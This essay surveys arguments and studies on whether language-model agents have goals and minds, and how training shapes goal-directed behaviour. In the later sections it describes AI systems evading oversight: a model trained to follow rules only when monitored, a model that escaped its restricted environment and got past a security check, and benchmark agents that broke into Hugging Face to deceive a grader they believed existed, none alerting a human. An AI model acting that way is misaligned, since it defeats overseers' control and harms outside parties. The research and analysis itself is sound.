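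Another commenter thinks training might favour real honesty. Suppose a model gains 1 point when it cheats unnoticed and loses 10 points when developers catch it. If they catch 10% of attempts, a model that always cheats averages 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1 points per attempt, so it would do better to be honest. But if the model can recognise situations in which they would catch only 1%, it can cheat only in those, average 0.99 − 0.1 = 0.89 points per attempt, and do better than an honest model. Byrnes expects a superintelligence to be good at recognising such situations. The commenter expects the overseers to improve too, since they can see everything a model does, run experiments on it and inspect its internal workings.

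The reply is strongest for systems that still get most of their abilities from human text, which Byrnes says include today's language models. It is much weaker for a system that has learned mainly from its own results, because less human conduct is left to preserve. Neither side has measured whether restraint fades as the share of reinforcement learning grows, or how quickly.

### What would count against Byrnes

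The fictional optimist complains that Byrnes has no evidence. Byrnes answers that no such evidence exists for either side, because superintelligence would differ systematically from the models people can observe. A commenter put the complaint more sharply, asking why anyone should care about a hypothetical machine when the people worried about it had defined it to be worrying.

A forecast about an unfamiliar system can be reasonable. Engineers can predict that a bridge will collapse under a load it has never carried because they have tested their theories on other bridges. Byrnes's argument needs the same kind of support, which is harder to get because good behaviour by itself could never count against it. If language models stay well behaved, he can say that they are still imitating. If they go far beyond human knowledge, he predicts that they will be ruthless, but he also thinks that a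 ruthless superintelligence would pretend to be kind while that served its purposes.

Asked whether he would change his mind if language models stayed harmless even after reinforcement learning dominated their training, he described three results that could confuse him. He would definitely be confused if a model trained by RLVR alone, without pretraining, wasn't ruthless. He would probably be confused if a model still wasn't ruthless after so much RLVR that its written reasoning was no longer recognisable as any language. And he might be confused if trained models did things that their base models had practically no chance of doing (he suggests 10^−100), however cleverly one sampled from them. He added that being confused would fall short of changing his mind.

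Zhang and colleagues' results are far from this last case. Power sampling failed on the AIME problems, but the base model still solved 30% of them with 16 ordinary attempts, compared with 40% for the RLVR model.

A better test would look inside the models. Byrnes predicts that if researchers could reliably detect scheming (pretending to cooperate while pursuing other aims) from a model's internal workings, they would definitely find it in a superintelligence trained by the methods he expects. Researchers could try a version of this test before superintelligence exists. They could first confirm that a method detects scheming in models deliberately trained to scheme, then apply it to models whose training includes more and more reinforcement learning relative to other methods. If it kept finding no scheming, even in models that had learned most of their abilities from reward, that would count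 against his claim that consequentialism brings ruthlessness by default.

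## What memory, continued learning and autonomy change

Byrnes thought that the models in his sealed box would have to keep changing their weights to get far beyond human knowledge. Deployed systems usually retain information in simpler ways. A system can keep information in its context window, in notes stored outside the model, or in its weights, and each of these removes different reasons for denying that the system has a mind or goals.

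### Three kinds of persistence

The context window is the text that a model can use when it produces its next token. Suppose a coding agent spends Monday looking for the cause of a crash. Its context window holds the user's request, the agent's commands and their output. If the software discards this text when the session ends, the agent starts Tuesday with no record of Monday's work.

Software can save an agent's notes in a file or database and later put some of them back into the context window. If the agent wrote on Monday that a crash seemed to come from the date parser, it can start there on Tuesday. Only the text is saved, not everything the model computed while writing it, and a note helps only if the software retrieves it when it is relevant.

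In continual learning, the system's own experience changes the model's weights after release. The agent might then be quicker to check any date parser for errors, even without a note about them.

A model with weights w gives each possible next token a probability p(token | h; w), where h is everything in the context window. During a session, h grows. If the system keeps notes, its software adds part of the store of notes, M, to h, and M changes from one session to the next. Only continual learning changes w. Erasing the context window and the store therefore returns a system with fixed weights to its state at release, but does not undo the changes that continual learning has made to w.

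| Kind of persistence | What survives the session | Reason for denial that it removes | Reason that it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the context window | Nothing | The system can't respond to new information | It keeps nothing between sessions |
| Stored notes | Whatever text the software saved | It keeps nothing between sessions | Its weights never change after release |
| Continual learning | Changes to the weights | Its weights never change after release | It is not alive, or only manipulates symbols |

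### Whether behaviour is stable enough for goals

To assess whether language models have beliefs and desires, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) ask in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* whether the models have internal states that represent the world and whether they have robust dispositions to act.

Researchers have found strong evidence of representation in language models. For example, one group trained a language model called Othello-GPT only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Probes could then read the state of each of the 64 squares from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%. The model also played equally well after an opening that the researchers had left out of its training, so it had not just memorised games.

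Goldstein and Levinstein reach no firm conclusion about language models' dispositions to act. A system with a desire should try different ways to achieve the same end, but a slight change in a prompt's wording can make a language model behave quite differently. They call this instability potentially the most serious threat to the view that language models have beliefs and desires.

They suggest two possible replies. Perhaps each session is a separate agent, so that a model playing chess wants to win and the same model writing a poem in another session has no interest in chess. Or perhaps one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains why the model behaves differently in different sessions.

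Memory affects these replies differently. If each session is a separate agent, its goal ends with the session, so it can't carry a plan into the next day. Stored notes remove this limit by letting the next session read the goal and the progress so far. But if training put one goal into the weights, that goal needs no memory. A model that tends to flatter its users would have that tendency in every new session. A system without memory may therefore fail to finish a long project, but it could still behave badly in the same way in every session.

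Notes can also make behaviour less stable. If a model is sensitive to wording, one mistaken or badly phrased note could mislead it in all later sessions. Evaluators could test for this by giving an agent the same task with its notes intact, then reworded, then deleted. If it pursues the same outcome each time, something other than the notes sustains the pursuit.

Earlier events within a session can change a model's behaviour too. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other player, the responder, rejects the offer. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a study in which an early version of ChatGPT tended to make higher offers if it had already played the responder, while a later version's offers did not change. The early version might have learned something from playing the responder, or it might only have been sensitive to any earlier text.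 Goldstein and Levinstein recommend testing whether such strategies persist across many different prompts.

Goldstein and Levinstein also discuss an objection based on the philosopher Grace Helton's argument that someone who has a belief must be able to change it in response to strong evidence against it. A model with fixed weights might seem unable to do this. They reply that models do adjust to corrections and examples in the context window, and that people also forget things they have learned. They allow that such a model may have only beliefs that are active at the moment, and no lasting ones. Stored notes would let a correction carry over to the next session. With continual learning, the information in the weights could change as well, which would greatly weaken the objection.

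### Sentences in a file as beliefs and desires

Stored notes that can carry a goal from one session to the next may also be beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini defend this view in *AI Wellbeing* (2025) for the characters in the virtual town, whose agency Butlin accepted. The characters' memories are sentences in a file, and the language model uses the relevant ones to write a plan for each day. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini identify a character's beliefs with statements in this file, and its desires with sentences of the form "You desire that ...".

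Their argument depends on what the sentences do. According to dispositionalists, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The character who was planning a Valentine's Day party acted in this way by asking other residents what activities they would like and using their answers. Interpretationists hold that a system has whatever beliefs and desires make the best sense of its behaviour, and the character's conversations would be hard to explain unless it wanted to hold the party. If AI systems can't be conscious, a theory on which desire requires a capacity for pleasure would imply that the character has no desires.

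Butlin denied that these characters have desires, and he sets stricter conditions for desire than Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini do. All three can still agree about what the characters will do.

A sentence in a file affects behaviour only if the software passes it to the model, and even then the effect may not be the obvious one. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) had two openly available models, Gemma and Qwen, play a trading system that had used inside information and was then asked by a manager about the source of the trade. Some versions of the prompt gave the system the objective of maximising quarterly returns. A model that followed this objective should have become more inclined to hide the source when hiding it protected the gains, and less inclined when hiding it forfeited them.

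With positively worded questions, the objective instead made both models more inclined to hide the source, whether concealment protected the gains or forfeited them. The increase was 12 percentage points for Gemma and 9 for Qwen when concealment protected the gains, and 3 and 4 points when it forfeited them. Shkolnikov treats the comparison as exploratory because checks on whether the models had taken in the payoffs fell below his standard. The result is still a reason not to read a system's desires directly from its files, since a stated goal can change behaviour without the behaviour serving that goal.

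Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, object to treating language agents as ordinary agents. They describe them as "ontologically stateless" despite external memory, because the underlying model retains nothing from one query to the next. They argue that an agent must keep its identity both within a session and across separate runs. They think language agents struggle to do either, because the model chooses its words partly at random, reacts strongly to small changes in wording and receives everything as text.

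However, only the model is stateless. The larger system includes the notes, so its store M changes even though the weights w stay the same. A computer's processor also keeps very little between tasks and reads the rest from a disk, but people don't call the computer stateless. Perrier and Bennett would have to explain why the notes don't belong to the agent. Their point about wording is stronger, because notes affect behaviour only through the model's reading of them. They recommend measuring an agent's stability before, during and after deployment.

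Even if no single agent persists, a project can continue. Nurses on successive shifts can complete a week's treatment by reading and updating the same chart. Similarly, if every session of a coding agent were a different agent, those agents could still work for weeks toward the outcome described in their shared notes.

In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) also deny that language models are agents, but only for now, and they name what is missing. On their account, an agent has an accessible history of what it has itself learned and achieved, and an adaptive repertoire of ways of acting that it can extend. It also develops new goals while pursuing its original ones. For example, a capuchin monkey that has learned to open food with a stone may start trying to crack open everything else it finds.

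The characters in the virtual town meet this account's conditions inside their simulation, although they sometimes retrieved the wrong memory or invented events. Coscientist, a system built on GPT-4, operated in the real world. It could search the web, read documentation, run code and control laboratory equipment, and it carried out chemical reactions. But it had a fixed set of tools and returned to its initial state after each experiment. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil proposed combining the two designs and thought systems meeting their conditions might exist by the time their article appeared.

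Their denial could therefore become false without any change to a model's weights. A coding agent that kept notes from one project to the next, worked on the open internet and wrote new tools for itself would have a history and an adaptive repertoire. It would be harder to tell whether the agent had developed new goals, because a decision to make the tests run faster, for example, might be a new goal or just a step in its assigned task.

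### Memory and consciousness

Memory and learning also play a part in arguments about consciousness, though these bear more on how people should treat AI systems than on what the systems will do. Chalmers (2023), in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, judges the language models of the time separately from the extended systems that might follow them. He considers six things that consciousness may require and that those models seemed to lack:

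- biology
- senses and a body
- models of the world and of themselves
- recurrent processing, meaning feedback loops that can keep internal states going over time
- a global workspace, which makes information available to many parts of a system
- unified agency, including stable goals and beliefs

For illustration, Chalmers supposes that each of the six features has at least a one-in-three chance of being necessary for consciousness. If these chances were independent, a system that lacked all six would have at most a (2/3)^6, or about 9%, chance of being conscious. He settles on a figure somewhere under 10% and warns against taking the numbers too seriously. For extended systems, he suggests a 50% chance that within a decade developers will build sophisticated ones with all the features except biology, and a 50% chance that such systems would be conscious. Together these give a 25% chance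 of conscious AI systems within a decade.

Memory is relevant to recurrent processing and perhaps to unified agency. If a system had both but lacked the other four, the same calculation would give at most (2/3)^4, or about 20%. But it is disputed whether text that returns to the context window is the right kind of recurrence. Chalmers calls it a limited form, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes a transformer's forward pass, the computation that produces each token, as not recurrent.

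Chalmers's low figure depends on what the models lacked, and he thinks every obstacle except perhaps biology is temporary. In an afterword from July 2023, he added that progress had been faster than expected. His judgement of GPT-3 therefore doesn't apply to later agents. His higher figure assumes that systems with the listed features would have an even chance of being conscious, which someone who thinks consciousness requires life would reject. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024), which Chalmers co-wrote, argues more cautiously that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious, robustly agentic or both by about 2035.

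Learning has a much larger role in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (Hoel, 2025). Hoel starts from the idea that scientists would test a theory of consciousness by comparing what it predicts from a system's internal workings with what they infer from the system's behaviour, such as its reports. Suppose two systems behave identically but work differently inside. If the theory predicts that only one is conscious, one of its predictions must conflict with the evidence from behaviour, and Hoel counts the theory as refuted. If the theory always makes the same prediction for systems that behave alike, it only restates their behaviour, and he calls it trivial.

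In principle, a lookup table could reproduce the behaviour of a language model with fixed weights by listing the model's response to every input. Hoel argues that only a trivial theory could count the table as conscious, since the table consists only of inputs and outputs. But he considers a theory refuted if it counts the model as conscious and the table as unconscious, because it makes different predictions about identical behaviour. He concludes that the model is not conscious.

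Hoel thinks humans may escape this argument because they learn continually. A fixed table might reproduce someone's present responses, but not how those responses change with experience. Language models also adapt during a conversation, but he attributes this to the software, which feeds the whole conversation back into the model each time. Given the same text, the model would produce the same probabilities on any day. Stored notes also change only the text the model receives, so by his reasoning only changes to the weights could help a model escape the argument.

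Hoel concludes only that basic deployed models, such as the original GPT-4 without additional components, are not conscious. He doesn't rule out that models are conscious during training. He also doesn't claim that continual learning would make a model conscious, and he suggests that attaching a small learning module might not be enough. His conclusion assumes that some informative and testable theory of consciousness is true. Without this assumption, he would have shown only that no such theory can count these models as conscious.

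The assumption is questionable, because something may be true even if no behavioural test could reveal it. Chalmers also finds it plausible that some forms of consciousness don't involve memory. If so, a system could have an experience without learning from it.

It is also unclear what should count as the system. Hoel calls a system static if, apart from randomness, the same input can't produce different outputs at different times. But someone who asks a chat application "What was my last question?" twice in a conversation should get different answers. The application adds the earlier messages to what the model receives, so the application is not static, although the model inside it is. Hoel could reply that storing text is not learning. He would then need an account of learning that distinguishes a growing transcript from a changing brain, and the requirement that theories be testable doesn't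 provide one. Perrier and Bennett face much the same question about whether notes are part of an agent.

### Autonomy as a fact about deployment

How long a system acts without supervision depends on the people who deploy it. A company can have someone approve each command a coding agent runs, or it can let an agent with the same weights work for days and check only the result. The model has the same dispositions either way, but the risk may be very different.

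Suppose that each of the agent's commands independently has a one in a thousand chance of causing serious damage, and that a task takes 500 commands. If nobody reviews them, the chance of serious damage is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. If a reviewer stops 90% of the harmful commands, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9999^500, or about 5%. This calculation suits ordinary mistakes better than the pursuit of a harmful goal, because an agent with such a goal might wait until nobody was checking.

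Barandiaran and Almendros accept that running a model in a loop partly frees it from just reacting to prompts, but this doesn't show that the model has goals of its own. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil distinguish systems that are only self-driven from those whose actions reflect their individual experience. A robotic laboratory that plans and runs experiments without human feedback is self-driven, but people still decide what it is for.

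Shkolnikov applies a similar distinction to an incident in July 2026, when AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He points out that the prompt supplied their objective. The software kept calling the models, returned the results of their actions, maintained their state and ran until it met a stopping condition that someone else had defined. He regards the incident as strong evidence of capability and of a control problem, but not of malicious agency in the models.

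By agency he means behaviour driven by the system's own objective. He claims that the prompt, the training data and the surrounding software can explain the deceptive behaviour in existing experiments, so the experiments don't show that the model originated an objective. He doesn't claim to have shown that all of a model's objectives come from the surrounding software.

In one of his own experiments, Shkolnikov gave the models an objective and a reason to hide the inside information, and compared this with also giving them a tactic for hiding it. Adding the tactic raised the preference for concealment by about 48 percentage points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. The objective and the reason alone were therefore not enough to produce the same behaviour, though he accepts that models may be able to work out deceptive strategies in other cases.

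He suggests that researchers can trace some of an agent's objectives by removing its software loop or changing its prompt. If an objective changes a great deal when the prompt changes, it probably came from the prompt. But if the agent merely stops when someone removes the loop, that is little evidence of what it had learned to pursue, because it can't run commands without the loop.

Whether an objective came from the prompt or from training also matters for a forecast. A user can replace an objective in the prompt, but one that training put into the weights will still be there in the next session. Calling both external hides the difference between an agent that will follow new instructions and one that may not.

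Shkolnikov also suggests that agency may require internal state that doesn't come entirely from the environment or software. He says bacteria and Venus flytraps have such state, and thinks machines might need to learn through interaction with the physical world to acquire it. A standard language model lacks it, because its weights and the text it has processed determine its state. An agent that wrote notes about events nobody had arranged would come somewhat closer to having it, and one that continually learned from such events would come closer still.

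Shkolnikov concedes that interaction with the world may not be enough to create an objective. A system can also pursue an outcome without state acquired through such interaction. A chess program does this, although its state comes entirely from its code and the moves so far. His condition may help to decide whether a goal is a system's own, but it doesn't help to predict whether the system will pursue that goal.

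### What systems retained by late 2026

Language agents have used stored notes since at least 2023, when researchers built the virtual town. The agents in the Hugging Face incident exchanged messages stored outside the models, so one agent's findings could reach others without any change to their weights. Denials of minds or goals based on a lack of memory between sessions were therefore out of date for many agents by late 2026.

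There is much less evidence that deployed models learned continually. In a January 2026 version of his paper, Hoel treated deployed models as static and continual learning as a research goal. Shkolnikov still assumed fixed weights when describing a standard language model in September 2026. Neither surveyed commercial products, so there may be exceptions. But an agent that remembers a user's preferences may only be reading saved notes, so evidence of continual learning would have to show that its weights had changed.

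Developers can also train a new version of a model on records of past conversations. Those conversations then affect the weights, but only in a version that developers can test before releasing it. If the weights of a running system changed from day to day, its developers would have to keep repeating their tests, because the earlier results would apply to a model no longer in use.

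## What tests and incidents show about training and goal-directed behaviour

Testing a model repeatedly during training shows how its behaviour changes while its architecture and the test stay the same. If reinforcement learning always made models more inclined to pursue their own goals, these tests should show a steady rise in behaviour that would serve those goals.

### Instrumental reasoning during RLVR

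Agents with very different goals may seek the same means, such as staying switched on or acquiring resources, because these help with almost any goal. AI researchers call this idea instrumental convergence. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested whether RLVR makes a language model more likely to express this kind of reasoning. They used OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model with 7 billion parameters whose developers released copies from many stages of its training. They tested 16 of these copies, called checkpoints: one from after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, one from after preference training, 13 from during RLVR, and the final model.

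Each checkpoint answered the same 76 prompts, which covered evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned and other deception. In one prompt, the model manages a small team on a five-day project. A team member falls ill on the first day, the boss may replace the model if the project looks likely to fail, and the model has to write that day's report. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 1 for instrumental reasoning, and answers scoring at least 0.5 counted as instrumental. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was a second judge.

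| Checkpoint of the 7B model | Instrumental answers | 95% interval | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% | 75.0% |
| After preference training | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% | 64.5% |
| RLVR step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% | 55.3% |
| RLVR step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% | 77.6% |
| End of RLVR | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% | 88.2% |

The number of instrumental answers rose from 19 after supervised fine-tuning to 35 at step 200 of RLVR, then fell to 9 by the end of RLVR. RLVR may have had little to do with the rise, because most of it came from preference training, before RLVR began. The nine checkpoints from step 50 to step 450 average 38.0%, almost the same as the rate after preference training. The rates just before and after step 200 were 34.2% and 38.2%, so the peak is probably partly chance. The fall is clearer, since 13 answers stopped being instrumental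 and 3 became so between supervised fine-tuning and the end of RLVR. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time.

For the same two tests of this fall, Alparslan and colleagues give p-values of 0.015 and 0.03 in their abstract but 0.009 and 0.02 in the body of the paper. All four are below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion. For a larger model from the same family, with 32 billion parameters, they tested only the two endpoints. The rate fell from 35.5% (interval 25.0–46.1%) to 22.4% (13.2–32.9%), with p-values of 0.034 and 0.029. But these p-values come from tests for a fall only. Testing for a change in either direction would roughly double them, putting the larger model's result above 0.05.

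A bigger problem is that the two judges often disagreed. Gemini agreed with GPT-4o on 68.75% of answers on average, but on only 55.26% at step 200, close to the 50% expected from tossing a coin. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that agreement was highest on the final model because its answers are easier to classify. Their figures suggest another explanation, which is that Gemini counted few or no answers as instrumental. At ten of the 16 checkpoints, the agreement rate equals the share of answers that GPT-4o did not count as instrumental, and at the other six the difference is at most three answers. At the end of RLVR, for example, GPT-4o counted 11.8% of answers as instrumental and the judges agreed on 88.2%.

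If Gemini counted almost no answers as instrumental at any stage, the judges agreed more at the end only because GPT-4o was counting fewer, and Gemini's scores support neither the rise nor the fall. Gemini's separate verdicts could show whether it did. Human ratings of a sample, which Alparslan and colleagues recommend, would show which judge was more accurate.

The limit on answer length may also have affected the rate. The study allowed at most 1,024 tokens per answer, and reasoning models often write more than that before they reach a conclusion. If the later checkpoints reasoned at greater length, more of their answers may have hit the limit before any plan appeared, which would have lowered the rate even if the plans had not changed. The paper doesn't list this among its limitations, but counting the answers that reached the limit at each checkpoint would show whether it matters.

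Even if the fall is real, it is weak evidence about long-horizon RL. Alparslan and colleagues point out that a reward for solving a mathematics or coding problem gives a model little incentive to gather resources or preserve itself. An agent that has to work on a server for days has more to gain from keeping its access. The study counts against the claim that any reinforcement learning steadily increases instrumental reasoning, but the researchers warn against using it as evidence that models trained by RLVR are broadly safe.

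### Whether an agent steers towards a goal

A model's actions are better evidence of a goal than what it writes about an imagined situation. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, by giving it a whole grid as text and having it move one square at a time towards a marked goal. On 7-by-7 grids, 97.3% of its moves were the best available, compared with 78.7% on 15-by-15 grids. Accuracy also fell from 100% on grids without inner walls to 66.6% on the most maze-like ones.

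Those mistakes might only show that the harder grids were too difficult for the model. To test whether the goal was guiding its moves, Arghal and colleagues reflected, rotated or transposed the grids, or swapped the start and the goal, all of which left the difficulty unchanged. None of these changes made a significant difference, so the model was probably not relying on a habit such as usually moving right. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key and reached the goal in every run.

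Arghal and colleagues then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short, it took the one with the key about two-thirds of the time. The researchers suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. The video-game system in Langosco's experiment had learned from its rewards to hoard keys, but GPT-OSS-20B may have acquired its weaker attraction to keys from text. A model can therefore pursue an assigned goal fairly reliably and still have habits that interfere with it.

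Arghal and colleagues also trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. The best probe identified roughly 70% of the squares and, even on the largest grids, located the model and its goal to within two squares on average. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% on average would have been correct on the reconstructed one. An inaccurate internal map of the grid may explain these mistakes better than the lack of a goal. But two of the four possible moves often lead closer to a goal, so some mistakes would be correct on an inaccurate map by chance, and the 57.9% is hard to interpret without knowing how many.

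Arghal and colleagues also used probes to look for plans. From activations recorded after the model had reasoned, a probe predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. From activations recorded before the reasoning, it predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing (0.25^5). So the model had some information about later moves before it started to reason in words. Arghal and colleagues have not shown that the model uses this information. When they altered the activations in one layer, at the positions the probes had read, the model's moves did not change.

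The goal in these experiments came from the prompt, and the model had already finished training. The results are good evidence that a language model can steer towards an outcome, but they don't show when in training it learned to do this. Running the same tests on a series of checkpoints might show that. Changing the goal partway through a test, or telling the model to stop, would show how easily it gives up an outcome it was pursuing.

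### Following rules only under observation

A model that accepts a rule may receive the same rewards as one that follows it only when someone is watching. Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues reported an experiment on this problem in *Training Natural Schemers* (October 2026). They gave Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, traits they thought ordinary training could produce. The modified model aimed to help as many people as possible over time, treated rules as means to an end, and knew how oversight works. None of its training examples showed it behaving differently when unobserved.

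They then trained it by reinforcement learning in three settings where a company rule limited how much it could help. In one of them, the model was a sales agent and was supposed to recommend a paid plan to customers who needed only the free one. The researchers monitored every training episode, and the model could discover this from its environment. A model that always followed the rule would therefore earn the same reward as one that followed it only under observation. They measured the difference with an "oversight flip":

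oversight flip = compliance rate when monitored − compliance rate when unmonitored

The average flip in the three settings ranged from 1 to 18 percentage points before reinforcement learning and from 43 to 95 points afterwards. Written reasoning about the consequences of oversight accompanied 2–26% of the model's monitored compliance before this training, depending on the setting, and 92–100% afterwards.

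Reinforcement learning amplified a tendency that earlier training had implanted, so these numbers are not strong evidence that it produces scheming on its own. A control model without the implanted traits went through the same reinforcement learning and showed no oversight-dependent behaviour in two of the three settings. It showed a small amount in the third, which the researchers attributed to its following company policy, because it didn't reason about oversight. The researchers had also worded the requests so that the model with the implanted traits would reason about oversight as much as possible before the reinforcement learning began.

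The behaviour spread from each setting to the others, but not to a separate test of whether the model would scheme to preserve itself. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues reproduced the effect fully in one Qwen model and partly in another, but not in the Nemotron models they tried. Forecasts of how reinforcement learning will change a model may therefore need to account for what the model was like when that training began.

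Mitrani Hadida and colleagues cite earlier work in which flawed rewards or narrow training led to broader misbehaviour. One example is a 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic of reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the intended task. The reward in the Kimi experiment had no such flaw, since it was given for exactly the compliance that the company's rule required. Developers would therefore not have found the problem by checking whether the reward was correct.

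A model can't adapt its behaviour to tests unless it can recognise them. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for this ability in six open models. In every model, a probe could distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary users' requests better than chance, although it may have relied partly on differences in style. The models rarely mentioned that they might be taking a test, and a judge found no sign of such awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers.

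Heidari and colleagues also tested OLMo-3 at several stages of training. The internal distinction was already present after pretraining, became clearer after supervised fine-tuning, and changed little after that. In the 7B model, the share of answers with at least a weak sign of awareness was 0.5% after pretraining, 3.7% after supervised fine-tuning and 3.2% in the final reasoning model. A growing ability to recognise tests is therefore unlikely to explain why the same model gave fewer instrumental answers at the end of RLVR. The comparison is imperfect because Heidari and colleagues used different prompts and did not test intermediate RLVR checkpoints. In the 32B model, the share of answers with at least a weak sign of awareness rose from 3.8% to 6.1% in the last stage.

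Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often generated statements that it was being tested.

### A model that kept trying

Tests also miss behaviour that appears only in longer or less controlled work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company's staff used a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when the limits of their environment blocked them, but this one often kept trying, sometimes by looking for ways around the limits.

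In one evaluation, the model found a better way to train a small language model. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions called for posting them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and then published the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

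The model was following an instruction when it did this, though the wrong one. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training this ability kept the model aligned for longer. So the model may have forgotten the instruction about Slack. But it would still have met the restrictions on outside access, and it spent an hour trying to get past them, which suggests that publication had become an outcome it was pursuing.

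Forgetting is a less plausible explanation for another case, in which the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to its problem. When a security check blocked the attempt, the model found a way around it. The model described this workaround in both its reasoning and its comments to the user, so it had registered the obstacle and wasn't hiding its actions from the user as a schemer would.

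OpenAI paused access, trained the model further and began monitoring whole sequences of actions. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. This account comes from the company that built the model, and it doesn't establish how often these failures occurred or which part of the training made the model so persistent. Still, anyone who had concluded from earlier models that language models stop when blocked would have been wrong about this one.

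### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were OpenAI's, and they were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

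OpenAI had told each agent to solve its task by exploiting one specified weakness in a program, and had warned that any other approach would fail. The benchmark's developers estimate that about 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. Many agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. They soon found a way to work out the correct answers, but they believed that a grader would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained improperly. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, no such grader existed, and the agents could have scored perfectly just by submitting the answers. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to deceive the supposed grader, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

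Wijk and colleagues used AI systems to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons. Ninety-seven were interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. Understanding the scorer was the main reason for about 60 of the 100.

The agents' mistake about the grader is useful evidence. An agent that already has the right answer and wants only to submit it doesn't need to do any more work. The agents' behaviour makes sense only if they believed that passing depended on how they had obtained the answer. An aim and a mistaken belief explain their choices better than either the true scoring method or their original instructions, and this is how people usually explain one another's behaviour.

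The agents had aims beyond getting a passing score for themselves. Some ran experiments for the group that were likely to ruin their own attempts, and few seem to have used other agents' discoveries without contributing. Some of those that took such risks believed they had already lost their chance of passing, so they may have sacrificed little. Training may also explain the cooperation, since one researcher mentioned that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate this possibility.

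The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One agent decided not to take part because the activity was malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access. A more typical response was "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A scan of the transcripts found three to six cases of an agent considering whether to alert a human, and no cases of an agent alerting one.

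The classifications of the agents' motives are less certain than the messages and the attack itself, which don't depend on those classifications. GPT-5.6 Sol, which some of the attacking agents also ran on, did much of the analysis, and the investigators had no time to inspect its classifications closely. They warn that it made errors and often adopted the perspective of the agents whose transcripts it was reading. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out some of what caused its actions.

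### What can be explained without goals

Deceptive behaviour can have simpler causes than a plan to deceive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) compares three cases. A stick insect deceives predators by its shape alone. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it outside, without considering what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. Changing the situation can help distinguish these causes. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who obviously doesn't believe it, that suggests a learned routine.

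Similar doubts arise about language models. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that developers trained by reinforcement learning to summarise loan applications. The reward favoured applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which the monitor did not penalise. It might have been concealing the reason for its judgements, or it might simply have learned to write harsher summaries for some nationalities. Because the task was narrow, Smith and colleagues expect the simpler explanation to be right.

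They add that a model may only be following instructions when it lies after a researcher has asked it to play a dishonest character. A prompt can also change what a model treats as true, so a statement that looks like a lie may match what the model believes at that moment.

In the Kimi experiment, the model could have learned to comply whenever it saw a sign of monitoring. A simple reflex is less likely because the behaviour spread to other settings and the model reasoned about consequences, but a more general reflex is still possible. Researchers could test this by telling the model that monitoring is switched on but that nobody will ever read the records. If the model still complied, it would probably be responding to the sign of monitoring, but if it stopped, the consequences it expected would better explain its behaviour.

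A deflationist can explain a good deal of the Hugging Face incident without mentioning goals. One agent wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it discovered the shared message board, and its training on human text is enough to explain that wording. The test had asked the agents to break into software, so hacking was part of the assignment. Some agents also gave others jobs to do, and 25 of the 100 agents joined the attack at least partly because of direct assignments or a division of labour.

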